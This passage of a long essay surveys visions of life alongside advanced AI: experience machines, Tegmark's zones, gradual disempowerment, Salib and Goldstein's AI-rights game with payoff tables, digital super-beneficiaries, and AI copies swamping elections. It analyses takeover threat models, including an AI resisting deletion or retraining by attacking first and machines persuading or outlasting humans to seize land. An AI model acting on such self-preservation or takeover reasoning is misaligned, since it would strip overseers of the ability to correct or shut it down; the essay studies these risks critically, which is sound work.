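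Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter the one-person machine. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so this result may be due to chance. If the link is real, the first people to enter would include many who might have chosen to stay in the real world if their depression had been treated.

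All these experiments leave out the people who run the machine. In 1989 Nozick had "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply it, and Weijers told participants to assume that it always worked. The encyclopedia reports that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that conflicted with the story's assumptions, such as fear of a malfunction. Such reasons would be sensible in response to a real offer, though the encyclopedia counts them as a failure of imagination.

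### Chalmers on virtual things

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual reality is genuine reality. He considers five things people might mean when they call something real, and applies them to virtual objects such as a sword in an online game:

1. It exists. The sword is a pattern of data in a computer.
2. It makes a difference. It can destroy a virtual shield and start an argument between players.
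3. It doesn't depend on anyone's mind. It is still there when everyone has logged off.
4. It isn't an illusion. An experienced player knows that it is virtual.
5. It is a genuine example of its kind. This varies, as it did with Danaher's avatar conversation and simulated apple.

He concludes that people can live meaningful lives in virtual worlds. He points out that the user of Nozick's machine lives out a script she chose beforehand, doesn't know she is in it, and is usually alone. People in an ordinary virtual world make choices, know where they are, and meet each other, so their projects and friendships can be as valuable as any outside. He grants that virtual worlds may lack some things people care about, such as wild nature and a long history. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also points to users who find meaning in Second Life, an online world where people build houses,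 run shops and make friends.

The philosophers Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman disagree, arguing that virtual objects are more like things in a story. When children pretend that a tree stump is a bear, the stump is real and the bear isn't. Similarly, the data behind a virtual sword are real, but they only help people imagine a sword that doesn't exist. Even if they are right, a virtual life can still have value, because two people who made friends while pretending to fight a bear would still be friends.

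Nozick wrote in 2000 that even if everyone were connected to the same virtual world, its contents would not be truly real, so he would not have agreed that the company of other people is enough. People who want to explore something nobody designed will agree with him, but those who mainly want to be with their friends have little reason to.

Chalmers's defence works much better for shared worlds than for Yampolskiy's private ones. If Rosa has forgotten that her valley is a simulation, it is an illusion, and if her neighbours feel nothing, she has no friends there. She still makes choices, so her life is better than a scripted one. But to have the rest of what Chalmers defends, she would have to remember that she is in a simulation and live with other conscious minds, and so compromise with them.

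### Bostrom on having every wish granted

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is partly a series of fictional lectures, Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. He assumes that machines are safe and that people govern themselves well, but he isn't predicting this future.

Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs and people are free for leisure, from deep redundancy, in which much of that leisure loses its point too. A machine would choose better presents than a person who enjoys shopping. A pill would keep people as fit as the gym did, and direct changes to the brain could teach them Spanish without lessons. Even some parenting would be hard to justify if a machine did it better. People could still do all these things, but they would no longer need to do them to get the results.

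The same technology could also alter the person. If Rosa were bored, she could look for something interesting to do or have the machine remove her capacity for boredom. Bostrom thinks that this could end the feeling of boredom, but that her life might still be boring in the sense that nothing in it deserved much interest. An example would be someone who spent a thousand years counting blades of grass with constant delight.

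He lists five things that could still make such lives good: pleasure, experiences with rich content such as beauty and understanding, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and ties to other people and their traditions. He takes pleasure very seriously and thinks people who dismiss it underestimate how good a mind could feel.

Purposes are the hardest to keep. Rosa could decide to cross the valley on foot and refuse all help, which would make her walk a game like those in Danaher's virtual utopia. Or she could have the machine give her a strong desire to do it. This would pass Frankfurt's test, and also Christman's, if she had asked for the desire knowing exactly what would happen. But if she could remove the desire as easily as she acquired it, it might not get her up the first steep hill. If she couldn't, she would have given up some control over her life.

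Other people can supply purposes that a machine can't take over. If Idris wants Rosa to sing at his birthday, a better singer won't do. Similarly, only Rosa can keep a promise she made to a friend who has died, and some ceremonies require human participants. In a private world with no other minds, Rosa would have only the purposes of this kind that she brought with her.

Bostrom's assumptions matter here because a machine that has to satisfy ten billion people on limited hardware can either build them bigger worlds or make them want less. Making them want less usually takes less computing power, and a person who needed no world, only a steady signal of contentment, would take the least. If the machine's owners had other uses for the computers, they would have a strong motive to move people in that direction, and those people would report being happier than ever.

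### All-powerful inside, dependent outside

Rosa can raise a mountain in her virtual world, but she can't stop anyone from switching off the computer that runs it. Companies that run virtual worlds already have this kind of power over their customers, though much less is at stake. In 2006 Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, closed the account of a lawyer called Marc Bragg after a dispute over how he had bought virtual land, and he lost access to everything he owned there. In 2023 the makers of Replika, an app that provides chatbot companions, stopped the chatbots from having erotic conversations, and some users felt that their partners had become strangers. In 2024 Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game *The Crew*, and people who had bought it could no longer play it, even alone.

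Bragg sued, and the company settled after a judge refused to force him into private arbitration. He could sue because he had a body, a profession and access to a court that Linden Lab didn't run. A visitor to a virtual world keeps some of these advantages. Her relatives can see her body, a doctor can disconnect her, and she may survive if the computers fail. These advantages shrink the longer she stays. After thirty years her muscles may be too weak to carry her, her skills may be useless, and if robots feed her, she depends on whoever controls them.

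An upload has no body to return to outside the virtual world. To leave, it would need someone to provide a robot or move its file to another computer, and the operator would have to cooperate. The operator could also pause the upload, copy it, or restore a version saved before it complained. Yampolskiy lists the ease of modifying and resetting uploads among their advantages, and it is an advantage if the upload decides when to do it. Whether uploading preserves the person is a separate question, since the upload would depend on the operator even if it did.

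The operator's power is also harder to resist in a private world than in a shared one. If the sky changed colour over a shared city, people could ask each other about it, keep records and organise a protest. Rosa could only ask her neighbours, and the operator controls what they say.

Yampolskiy says that securing the physical world remains an unsolved problem, but expects that world to be easier to protect once most people have left it. He quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagines a single machine ruling the physical world and keeping everyone's computers safe. With most people gone, there would be fewer saboteurs, but also fewer people who could notice that the machine was neglecting those in its care, or do anything about it.

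People could reduce the danger by keeping their bodies, sharing worlds, waking up at fixed intervals, and having some people stay outside to inspect the machines. They would have to insist on these conditions before they went in, while they could still refuse. De Brigard's samples were small, but his results suggest that many people wouldn't leave afterwards even if they could. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, describes a more extreme possibility for closed communities, in which the rulers use AI to create members who never want to leave. An operator who could do that to Rosa might not need to stop her from leaving.

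## Tegmark's zones and coexistence through property

In the "libertarian utopia" in *Life 3.0*, ordinary people, cyborgs, uploads and many superintelligent machines share the Earth, and Conn gives property rights as the reason they do so peacefully. The scenario relies on landowners being in a better position than people who live in simulations, who depend on whoever runs the computers. Anyone who wants the owners' land has to offer them something for it. Tegmark presents this future as one of twelve to think about, and explains why it may never happen.

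### Machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones

Tegmark divides the Earth into three kinds of territory. In the machine zones, robot-run factories and computing centres cover the ground, and nothing biological lives there. In the mixed zones, people live among robots, cyborgs and uploads that can move from one robot body to another. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence or above. Life there is much like life today, with less poverty and better medicine, and the residents know little about what the cleverer minds elsewhere are doing.

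The bridge engineer and her uploaded father could live in a mixed zone. Her neighbour on the council would probably choose a human-only zone, which the engineer could not enter because of her implant.

In Tegmark's scenario, there is no world government. The superintelligent machines have agreed among themselves to protect private property, including that of humans, and they enforce no other rule. The human-only zones exist because groups of landowners decided early on never to sell to non-humans. The machines become far richer relative to these people than Bill Gates is relative to a beggar, but this hardly affects life in the zones because the two sides trade so little. Tegmark compares the residents to the Amish, whose farms still work although their neighbours have tractors.

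### Selling a field to a machine

People in the mixed zones can't live on wages, because machines do every job more cheaply. Machines can make nearly everything they need except more land on Earth, so land becomes enormously expensive compared with other goods. In Tegmark's story, most landowners sell a small part of their land for an income that will support them and their descendants forever.

How much such a promise costs depends on the interest rate. If a yearly payment grows at a steady rate for ever, the whole series is worth

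value = first payment / (interest rate − growth rate)

Suppose a family sells a field in return for $100,000 a year forever, adjusted for inflation. If investments earn 30% a year, that income is worth 100,000 / 0.30, or about $333,000 today. If they earn 2%, it is worth $5 million. Machines in a booming economy can therefore promise people permanent comfort at very little cost.

The family may have sold for far too little. If it had leased the field for a rent that started at $100,000 and rose by 27% a year as land became scarcer, the lease would have been worth $100,000 / 0.03, or about $3.3 million.

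The arrangement also does nothing for people who have no land to sell. An equal division of the Earth's land would give each person about 1.8 hectares, including ice and desert, but billions of people own none.

### Twenty years later

Suppose the economy is worth $100 trillion when the family sells its field, and grows by 30% a year. After *t* years it is 1.3^*t* times as large.

| Years after the sale | Family's yearly income | Size of the economy | Family's share |
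|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100 trillion | 1 part in 1 billion |
| 5 | $100,000 | $371 trillion | 1 part in 3.7 billion |
| 10 | $100,000 | $1,379 trillion | 1 part in 13.8 billion |
| 20 | $100,000 | about $19,000 trillion | 1 part in 190 billion |

After 20 years the family can still buy everything it bought at the start, but its share is about 190 times smaller and it has lost its bargaining power. If land prices have risen with the economy, a plot that once cost one year's income now costs 190 years' income, so the family can't buy the field back. If a machine next door wants to divert the river, it can spend far more on lawyers than the family will earn in its lifetime. The family can't threaten to withhold anything either, since it has already sold the field.

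The family could have avoided most of this by investing the $333,000 at 30%. If it spent 3% of its wealth each year, its wealth would grow by 27% a year. It would have to live on about $10,000 in the first year, but its spending would pass $100,000 within ten years. After 20 years it would be 119 times as rich and would still have 63% of its original share of the economy.

Even the family's comfort depends on the contract's measure of inflation. Machines would do most of the buying, so an index of all prices would mostly reflect what they buy. If computing got so cheap that this index fell by 10% a year while food prices stayed the same, the family's income would drop to about $12,000 after 20 years, though under the contract it would still count as unchanged in real terms.

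### Why Tegmark doubts it would last

Tegmark wonders why the machines would keep respecting human property. In his scenario nobody else is strong enough to challenge them, so people own land only because the machines honor an agreement among themselves. Even if the machines behave scrupulously, they dominate every landowner in Pettit's sense.

Superintelligent machines might not need to break the agreement, because they could persuade people to sell their land. Native Americans' landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, after the US Congress divided much of their communal land into individual plots. The government sold some of the land to settlers as surplus, and owners lost much of the rest through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. A superintelligent machine would be a far better negotiator than any land agent of the 1890s. A human-only zone's ban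 on selling to non-humans is a sensible defence, but it would fail if machines persuaded the residents to repeal it.

Birth rates could also fall until few people were left to own anything, and machines that waited could then get the land without taking it from anyone. South Korean women now have about 0.75 children on average. If that continued, each generation would be just over a third the size of the one before, and after four generations there would be about one person for every sixty today.

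Tegmark also worries that some suffering would be legal. If the law protected only property, a man who owned a copy of his enemy's upload could torture it for as long as he liked. People without property could also fare badly. Tegmark cites Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which automation leaves most Americans without work and the authorities feed them and house them in bleak, robot-run blocks with contraceptives in the water.

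### Abolishing property

*Manna* also describes a happier society in Australia, which Tegmark uses as a model for his "egalitarian utopia". People, cyborgs and uploads live there without private property or superintelligent machines. Robots make the goods, anyone may copy any design, and everyone receives the same income. The egalitarian utopia was the most popular scenario in a poll Tegmark conducted, according to *Life 3.0*.

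Nobody's share in this society shrinks while a neighbour's grows by 30% a year, so people keep much more power over one another's decisions. However, they have to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, and Tegmark doubts they could do so for ever while technology keeps improving. He also points out that the robots do all the work and have no rights. The libertarian utopia is fairer to them, since any intelligent being there can own property.

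Two of Tegmark's other scenarios could keep an egalitarian society stable. In the "Gatekeeper" scenario, as Conn summarises it, a machine interferes only to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence, but this permanently halts technological progress. The "Benevolent Dictator" enforces strict rules for everyone's good, and most people approve of it, but they have no part in deciding humanity's future.

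### How institutions could stop needing people

The landowners in Tegmark's scenario face the risk that the machines will decide to break their agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if every machine followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions on their side deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

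Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example for the economy. You can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you can pay for it because somebody wants your work too. About 60% of the US economy's income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If machines did the work, the wages would stop, and firms would turn to whoever still had money. A firm that kept people in charge of its machines would lose business to quicker rivals. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make the machines even more necessary. In a simple model the researchers present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so workers might see no warning in their pay.

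In the past, a set of ideas that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, which helped protect human culture. Machines that write, select and pass on most of what people read could keep such ideas going without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, and the posts entered the text that companies use to train new models. Later, a few lines of prompting were enough to make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, but it persisted even though nobody had set out to preserve it.

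Governments have historically extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed automated companies and used automated police would have much less reason to fear its citizens or invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the people who matter to them while ignoring the rest.

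The oil comparison is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so even the oil states give little idea of how a government would treat people it didn't need at all.

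Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to make up for the failure of another would give that institution more power over people. If the state taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, for instance, it would have economic power over citizens who had lost their economic influence on the state. If people asked the government to protect them from machine-made propaganda, they would be giving it more control over what they read.

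The family that sold its field is an example of what they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities, or firms stop maintaining the supply chains that feed people. People without enough to eat might still have marvellous virtual worlds, because entertainment could remain cheap.

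Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem as it develops, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions machines make and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour's and capital's. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

### Marx and the coal miner

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think such predictions repeat Karl Marx's mistake about industry. Marx was right that industrialisation pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but wrong to conclude that only a revolution could help. Markets created new kinds of work and democracies built welfare states, so wages today are far higher than in his time. Nobody then could have guessed that ultrasound technicians would take coal miners' place in the economy. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democratic governments to keep finding solutions that no one can foresee,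 though they accept that these institutions may need radical changes. For example, ordinary elections might not work if AI voters could copy themselves.

This is a fair warning against extending a trend in a straight line. But the miner's grandchildren found other jobs because employers still needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens when employers no longer need them. Goldstein and Salib also credit democracy with letting governments commit to sharing wealth and so avoid revolution. A government with automated police would have less reason to make that commitment, so people who wanted it would be wise to secure it early.

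*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume that AI will improve without interruption while people lose their influence. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might stop the process by electing a government that banned the machines, or by starting a war that destroyed the chip factories.

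People might also hope that the machines that work for them would warn them. A loyal adviser would have told the family not to accept a fixed income, but it would be less help with choices that make sense for each person and harm everyone collectively. If all your competitors have handed their firms over to machines, an honest adviser will probably tell you to do the same.

### Whether the machines would take everything

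Guive Assadi argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that machines would respect the property even of people who did no work and lived entirely off their investments. Taking it, he says, might damage capital markets in general. His proposal would let AIs own property too, but doesn't require them to want human labour.

Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and machines own the rest. The machines would end up poorer if seizing that 1% frightened investors enough to cut the value of everything else by slightly more than 1%. If the human share had already shrunk by a factor of 190, a fall of about 0.005% would be enough. As the family's share shrank, it would lose bargaining power but also become less worth robbing, unless it still owned land that the machines wanted.

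But investors might not be alarmed. British investors kept putting money into American railways while the United States was taking land from Native Americans, because they didn't expect to be next. Machines might also see human property as a separate case, though this would be harder if people and machines owned shares in the same companies. Older machines might also want to keep the rule, since newer and cleverer ones could come to regard them as obsolete. Hanson made a similar point about short people, who are safer when others fear being the next victims.

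One commenter on *on owning galaxies*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, treats the survival of property as one of several possibilities. If the machines don't share human aims, people will own nothing. If the machines serve the moral good, they might redistribute everything, but such machines are very hard to build and companies have little reason to try. The commenter thinks there is also a strong chance that machines will follow the written instructions of the company that made them, in the spirit the company intended. What ordinary people owned would then depend heavily on what a few companies wrote.

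### Whether ownership would keep people influential

Even secure property might not give people much influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that the existing distribution of wealth would become permanent. Machines would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good investment advice and earn the same return. Someone with a thousand times your wealth at the start would still have a thousand times as much a century later, if you both saved the same proportion. People as a group would at least keep their share of total wealth, as long as they didn't spend too much of their returns.

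*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives a historical reason to doubt even that. Before the industrial revolution, most capital was land. Industrialists started with much less capital than landowners, but their factories and supply chains earned much higher returns and could expand far faster than any estate. The landowners lost their dominance to the industrialists even though they kept their land. Superintelligent machines could likewise create kinds of capital that people neither own nor understand well enough to buy.

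Goldstein and Salib point out that an owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. They mean this to reassure readers who fear monopolies, but it applies equally to a family holding out for a better price for its land. This is a serious problem for Tegmark's scenario, in which land is the main thing people have to sell. Machines could build under the sea or in space instead, leaving the family with a field that only other humans wanted.

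Much of the new wealth might come from space. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that whoever reaches resources there first will keep them, and he has raised the idea of dividing them equally among everyone. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized holdings, even if the first to arrive gets them, because billions of tiny shares would make deals expensive and let single owners block them. Their approach may well be more efficient, but the first to arrive would be machines or the companies that ran them, and other people would depend on trade and taxes to get any of the wealth.

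Others would give people capital as well as income. According to Epoch AI's *controlling the capital after agi*, the main dispute is how much control citizens should have over the capital itself. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. A monthly payment alone would leave people without capital, like the family that sold its field. Shares would grow with the economy, and voting shares would also give people a say in what the companies do. But people who were free to sell their shares might soon lose them, so a scheme to preserve their influence would probably have to limit what they could do with their property.

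### The workshops on life after AGI

In July 2025, Kulveit, his co-author David Duvenaud and others held a workshop in Vancouver on whether there are any good "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", meaning arrangements that could last once machines have overtaken people.

Several speakers discussed competition, which could undermine any agreement to respect property. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether decent societies could hold out against "locusts", his name for beings that turn every resource into more of themselves. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued in work with Allan Dafoe that competition has sometimes forced states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a mathematical model in which two rival states could maintain their citizens' welfare. Richard Ngo thought people should stop hoping for equality and aim for a healthy unequal relationship,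 like that of a child with a good parent, although children usually catch up with their parents as they grow up.

One of the workshop's organisers concluded afterwards that nobody had yet described a convincing route to a future in which machines respected human interests. He thought the best plan on offer was still roughly to ask the machines for advice and hope that people could keep what they owned. He didn't think humanity was obviously doomed, but he worried that the workshop would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

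After a second workshop in San Diego that December, another organiser reported that nobody had good answers yet, but people were starting to agree on useful ways to think about the problem. Anna Yelizarova, who works on how to share the gains from AI, had stressed how expensive a proper income for everyone on Earth would be. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, or 80% of the $100 trillion economy in the family's example. After 20 years of 30% annual growth, the same payments would take only about 0.4% of it. The economist Anton Korinek warned against looking only at falling costs, because what people can afford depends on relative prices. If the prices of land and food rose with the economy, $10,000 would buy very little.

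A worldwide income would therefore be easiest to afford when people had the least power to demand it. People would do better to secure a share of the economy's output while employers and governments still needed them, even if the first payments were small.

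## Legal rights as a basis for peer relations with AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people would be safer among powerful machines if the machines had something to lose by harming them. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. The proposal doesn't depend on whether an AI can feel anything, since corporations already have these rights and have no feelings.

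The proposal is meant for AIs of "moderate power", which plan ahead, have goals that differ from people's, and are roughly as capable as humans. Such an AI could win or lose a fight with humanity. People can switch off a weaker AI, and an AI strong enough to win without risk or losses would have no reason to bargain.

### Why each side would strike first

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain it at any time, and the courts and police would support the company. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to do so, since an AI that shares 40% of its goals is worth less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its current goals once the company deletes or retrains it, so it has good reason to resist, and to act before the company does.

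Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein invented the figures, and the argument at this stage depends only on how the figures rank.

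Harsh penalties wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. A right not to be deleted might work a little better. Suppose people who aren't allowed to delete AIs make them work instead, with a payoff of 1,500 for AIs that obey and 3,500 for humans. The AIs would obey, since fighting back would bring them only 1,000. But this peace would last only while people kept exploiting them, because if people left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best by attacking.

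The peace also depends on the exact figures. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs would also suspect humans of planning to take back a right they had given up so much to grant.

### How trade changes the game

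A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a side that broke it would leave nobody able to sue. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals. For example, an AI that needs computing time for its own purposes might design a vaccine in exchange for time on computers that people own. Without enforceable contracts, even this deal is a small prisoner's dilemma, because whoever delivers first may get nothing back. If courts make a side that cheats pay damages, both sides do better by delivering. In the example, each gains 3 from every trade.

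That is tiny compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But an attack can succeed only once, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, and the table looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Rights change only the payoffs for mutual peace. An AI facing peaceful humans used to gain 2,000 by attacking them, but would now lose by doing so. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting than by trading. Rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and each side still has to guess what the other will do.

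You can work out how confident the AIs would have to be. If lasting trade is worth *V* to them, and *p* is the chance that humans will go on trading, then trading is worth *pV* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

The AIs have to be 99.9% sure that the humans will cooperate if *V* is 5,001, but only about 17% sure if *V* is 10,000. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than conquest before suspicious parties will risk it, and Salib and Goldstein expect that it would be. They also think people could reassure the AIs by granting them rights early, while people could still get the AIs' work for free, because giving that up would show that they were sincere.

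### Whether future trade is worth enough

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their simple model and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less to a player than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / *d*. When *d* is 0.1%, the total never passes 3,000, however many trades there are, and attacking yields more. Trading yields more only if *d* is below 0.06%.

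A risk that the trading will stop has the same effect. With one trade a day, a 0.06% risk per trade comes to about 20% a year. An AI that saw a 20% chance each year of losing its rights, perhaps because voters repealed them, would have no reason to prefer trade. The figures are invented, but any version of the game has some threshold of this kind.

In the model, a player that attacks also forfeits whatever it earned from earlier trades. But a real AI could trade for ten years, keep its savings and then attack. Only the profits it still expected would deter it, so the bargain would always have to be worth keeping, even after the AI had become much stronger.

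Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. And all these cases involve humans, who need each other's work more than a superintelligence might need theirs.

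### Trading with something better at everything

Economists argue that an AI that does everything better than people could still have a reason to hire them, because people may have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they give up less by doing them. Suppose an AI that runs on one chip is searching for mathematical proofs, and somebody has to inspect its servers. Inspecting them itself would take time away from the proofs, so the AI could gain by hiring a person to do it.

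| In one hour | Proofs | Inspections | Proofs given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is 1,000 times better than the person at finding proofs and 20 times better at inspections. But if she spends an hour doing five inspections, the AI saves three minutes, in which it can find 50 more proofs. It could give her five of them, which is five times what she could have found in that hour, and keep 45. Both gain, and both would still gain if the AI became ten times better at both jobs.

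Salib and Goldstein think such trade could last a very long time, provided the AI is short of something that people don't need to survive. Their main example is advanced chips. They say people might become immensely wealthy this way.

Comparative advantage guarantees only that some wage would suit both sides, and that wage may be too low to live on. An hour of the inspector's work saves three minutes of a chip's time, so the AI would never pay her more than those three minutes are worth. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that is 10 cents. She could earn $3 an hour only if chips rented for at least $60 an hour. Being paid in proofs wouldn't help if she couldn't sell them for food.

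Chips would stay expensive only if supply could not keep up with demand. The economist Noah Smith, whose argument Salib and Goldstein adopt, expects superhuman AI to be so valuable in some uses that other jobs would still go to people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how, if manufacturers kept adding hardware and copies, wages could instead fall towards the cost of running a machine, as they do for Hanson's emulated workers.

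Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it didn't keep them all employed. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He observes that there was always some wage at which they could all have kept their jobs, but it wouldn't have paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own property, so they could live on their savings if the machines respected their property rights.

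### When taking is cheaper

Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They reply that a more powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead. But people also need land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would produce roughly 30 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about fifteen of today's most powerful AI chips. The inspector's labour replaces a twentieth of one chip, so on these figures her share of the cropland would be worth about 300 times as much to the AI.

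Whether the AI would take the land depends on what it would lose by fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect an average of 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than that. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, fighting would be worth about 98% to the AI, so people couldn't hold out for more than about 2%. The two sides might still sign a treaty and keep it, but the terms would reflect their relative strength.

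People could get better terms by making war more destructive for AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. If it destroyed 30% of what the AI was fighting for, people could demand up to 31% of the stakes, even with their poor chance of winning. They would also have to convince the AI that the system worked and that the AI couldn't disable it.

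The other safeguards are legal. Once AIs own property, courts can fine them, so governments can impose duties on them. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and would require them to report how they used their computing power. They would base fines on how much an offence helped an AI gain power, since it might do so long before it did any damage. They also suggest that brain-computer interfaces might help people find new work that AIs would want to pay for.

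Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its earnings to grow so strong that it no longer needed to trade with humans or feared fighting them. They still favour granting rights, because in their model humans and AIs would otherwise attack each other almost at once. That assumption may overstate the case for rights. If people could control AIs for decades without granting them rights, granting them might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

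Under Assadi's argument about capital markets, described in the previous section, people would be protected even if their labour were worthless. The argument therefore covers the case in which Salib and Goldstein's fails, provided the machines care what other investors think.

### Minds that gain more from resources

Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds whose interests matter for their own sake could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. For example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year. If a month of life counts equally for the person and for each digital mind, the digital minds get 120 times as much well-being from that energy.

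AIs might also enjoy life more than humans do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, but no single meal can improve its chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers could design a mind without this imbalance. They could also give it wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

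People who think a government should spend money where it does most good would have to accept that almost all of it would go to digital minds instead of humans. Giving every digital mind a fixed payment wouldn't solve the problem, because the recipients could make more copies, who would need payments too. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that satisfying them naively could be a disaster for humanity. They want people to plan which kinds of digital minds to create.

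*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the original paper for conflating two claims, that one digital mind might outweigh a human and that a great many digital minds might do so together. Elections raise only the second problem, since a copy of a digital mind could have one vote without mattering more than a person.

### Ten million and one copies

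Suppose a state has 10 million human voters and gives every AI a vote. One AI makes copies of itself until there are 10,000,001 of them. If everyone votes, the copies are a majority, and because they start out identical, they will probably all vote the same way. If each copy costs $2 an hour to run and exists only for the hour of the vote, winning the election costs about $20 million. If the humans split 5.1 million to 4.9 million, only 200,001 copies are needed to reverse the result.

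A minimum voting age would only delay this, since the AI could make its copies 18 years in advance. Denying AIs the vote would prevent it altogether. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on votes, but they point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have enforceable contracts without political rights. Governments seldom tax these groups into ruin, because doing so would lose them the benefits of doing business together. Salib and Goldstein are firmer in thinking that AIs should have no right to copy themselves freely.

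If AIs are to have some political power, the state could limit it in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect in this state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 million AI voters | AIs have 9% of the votes | Officials have to find unregistered copies, including those on foreign computers |
| One vote for all copies of an original | The copies have one vote between them | Copies that have lived apart for decades may disagree |
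| AIs together have 20% of the votes, however many there are | Each copy's vote counts for a quarter of a person's | If AIs vote together, they need only 37.5% of the humans to win |
| Separate chambers for humans and AIs | Either side can block a new law | Deadlock helps whichever side gains from the old laws |

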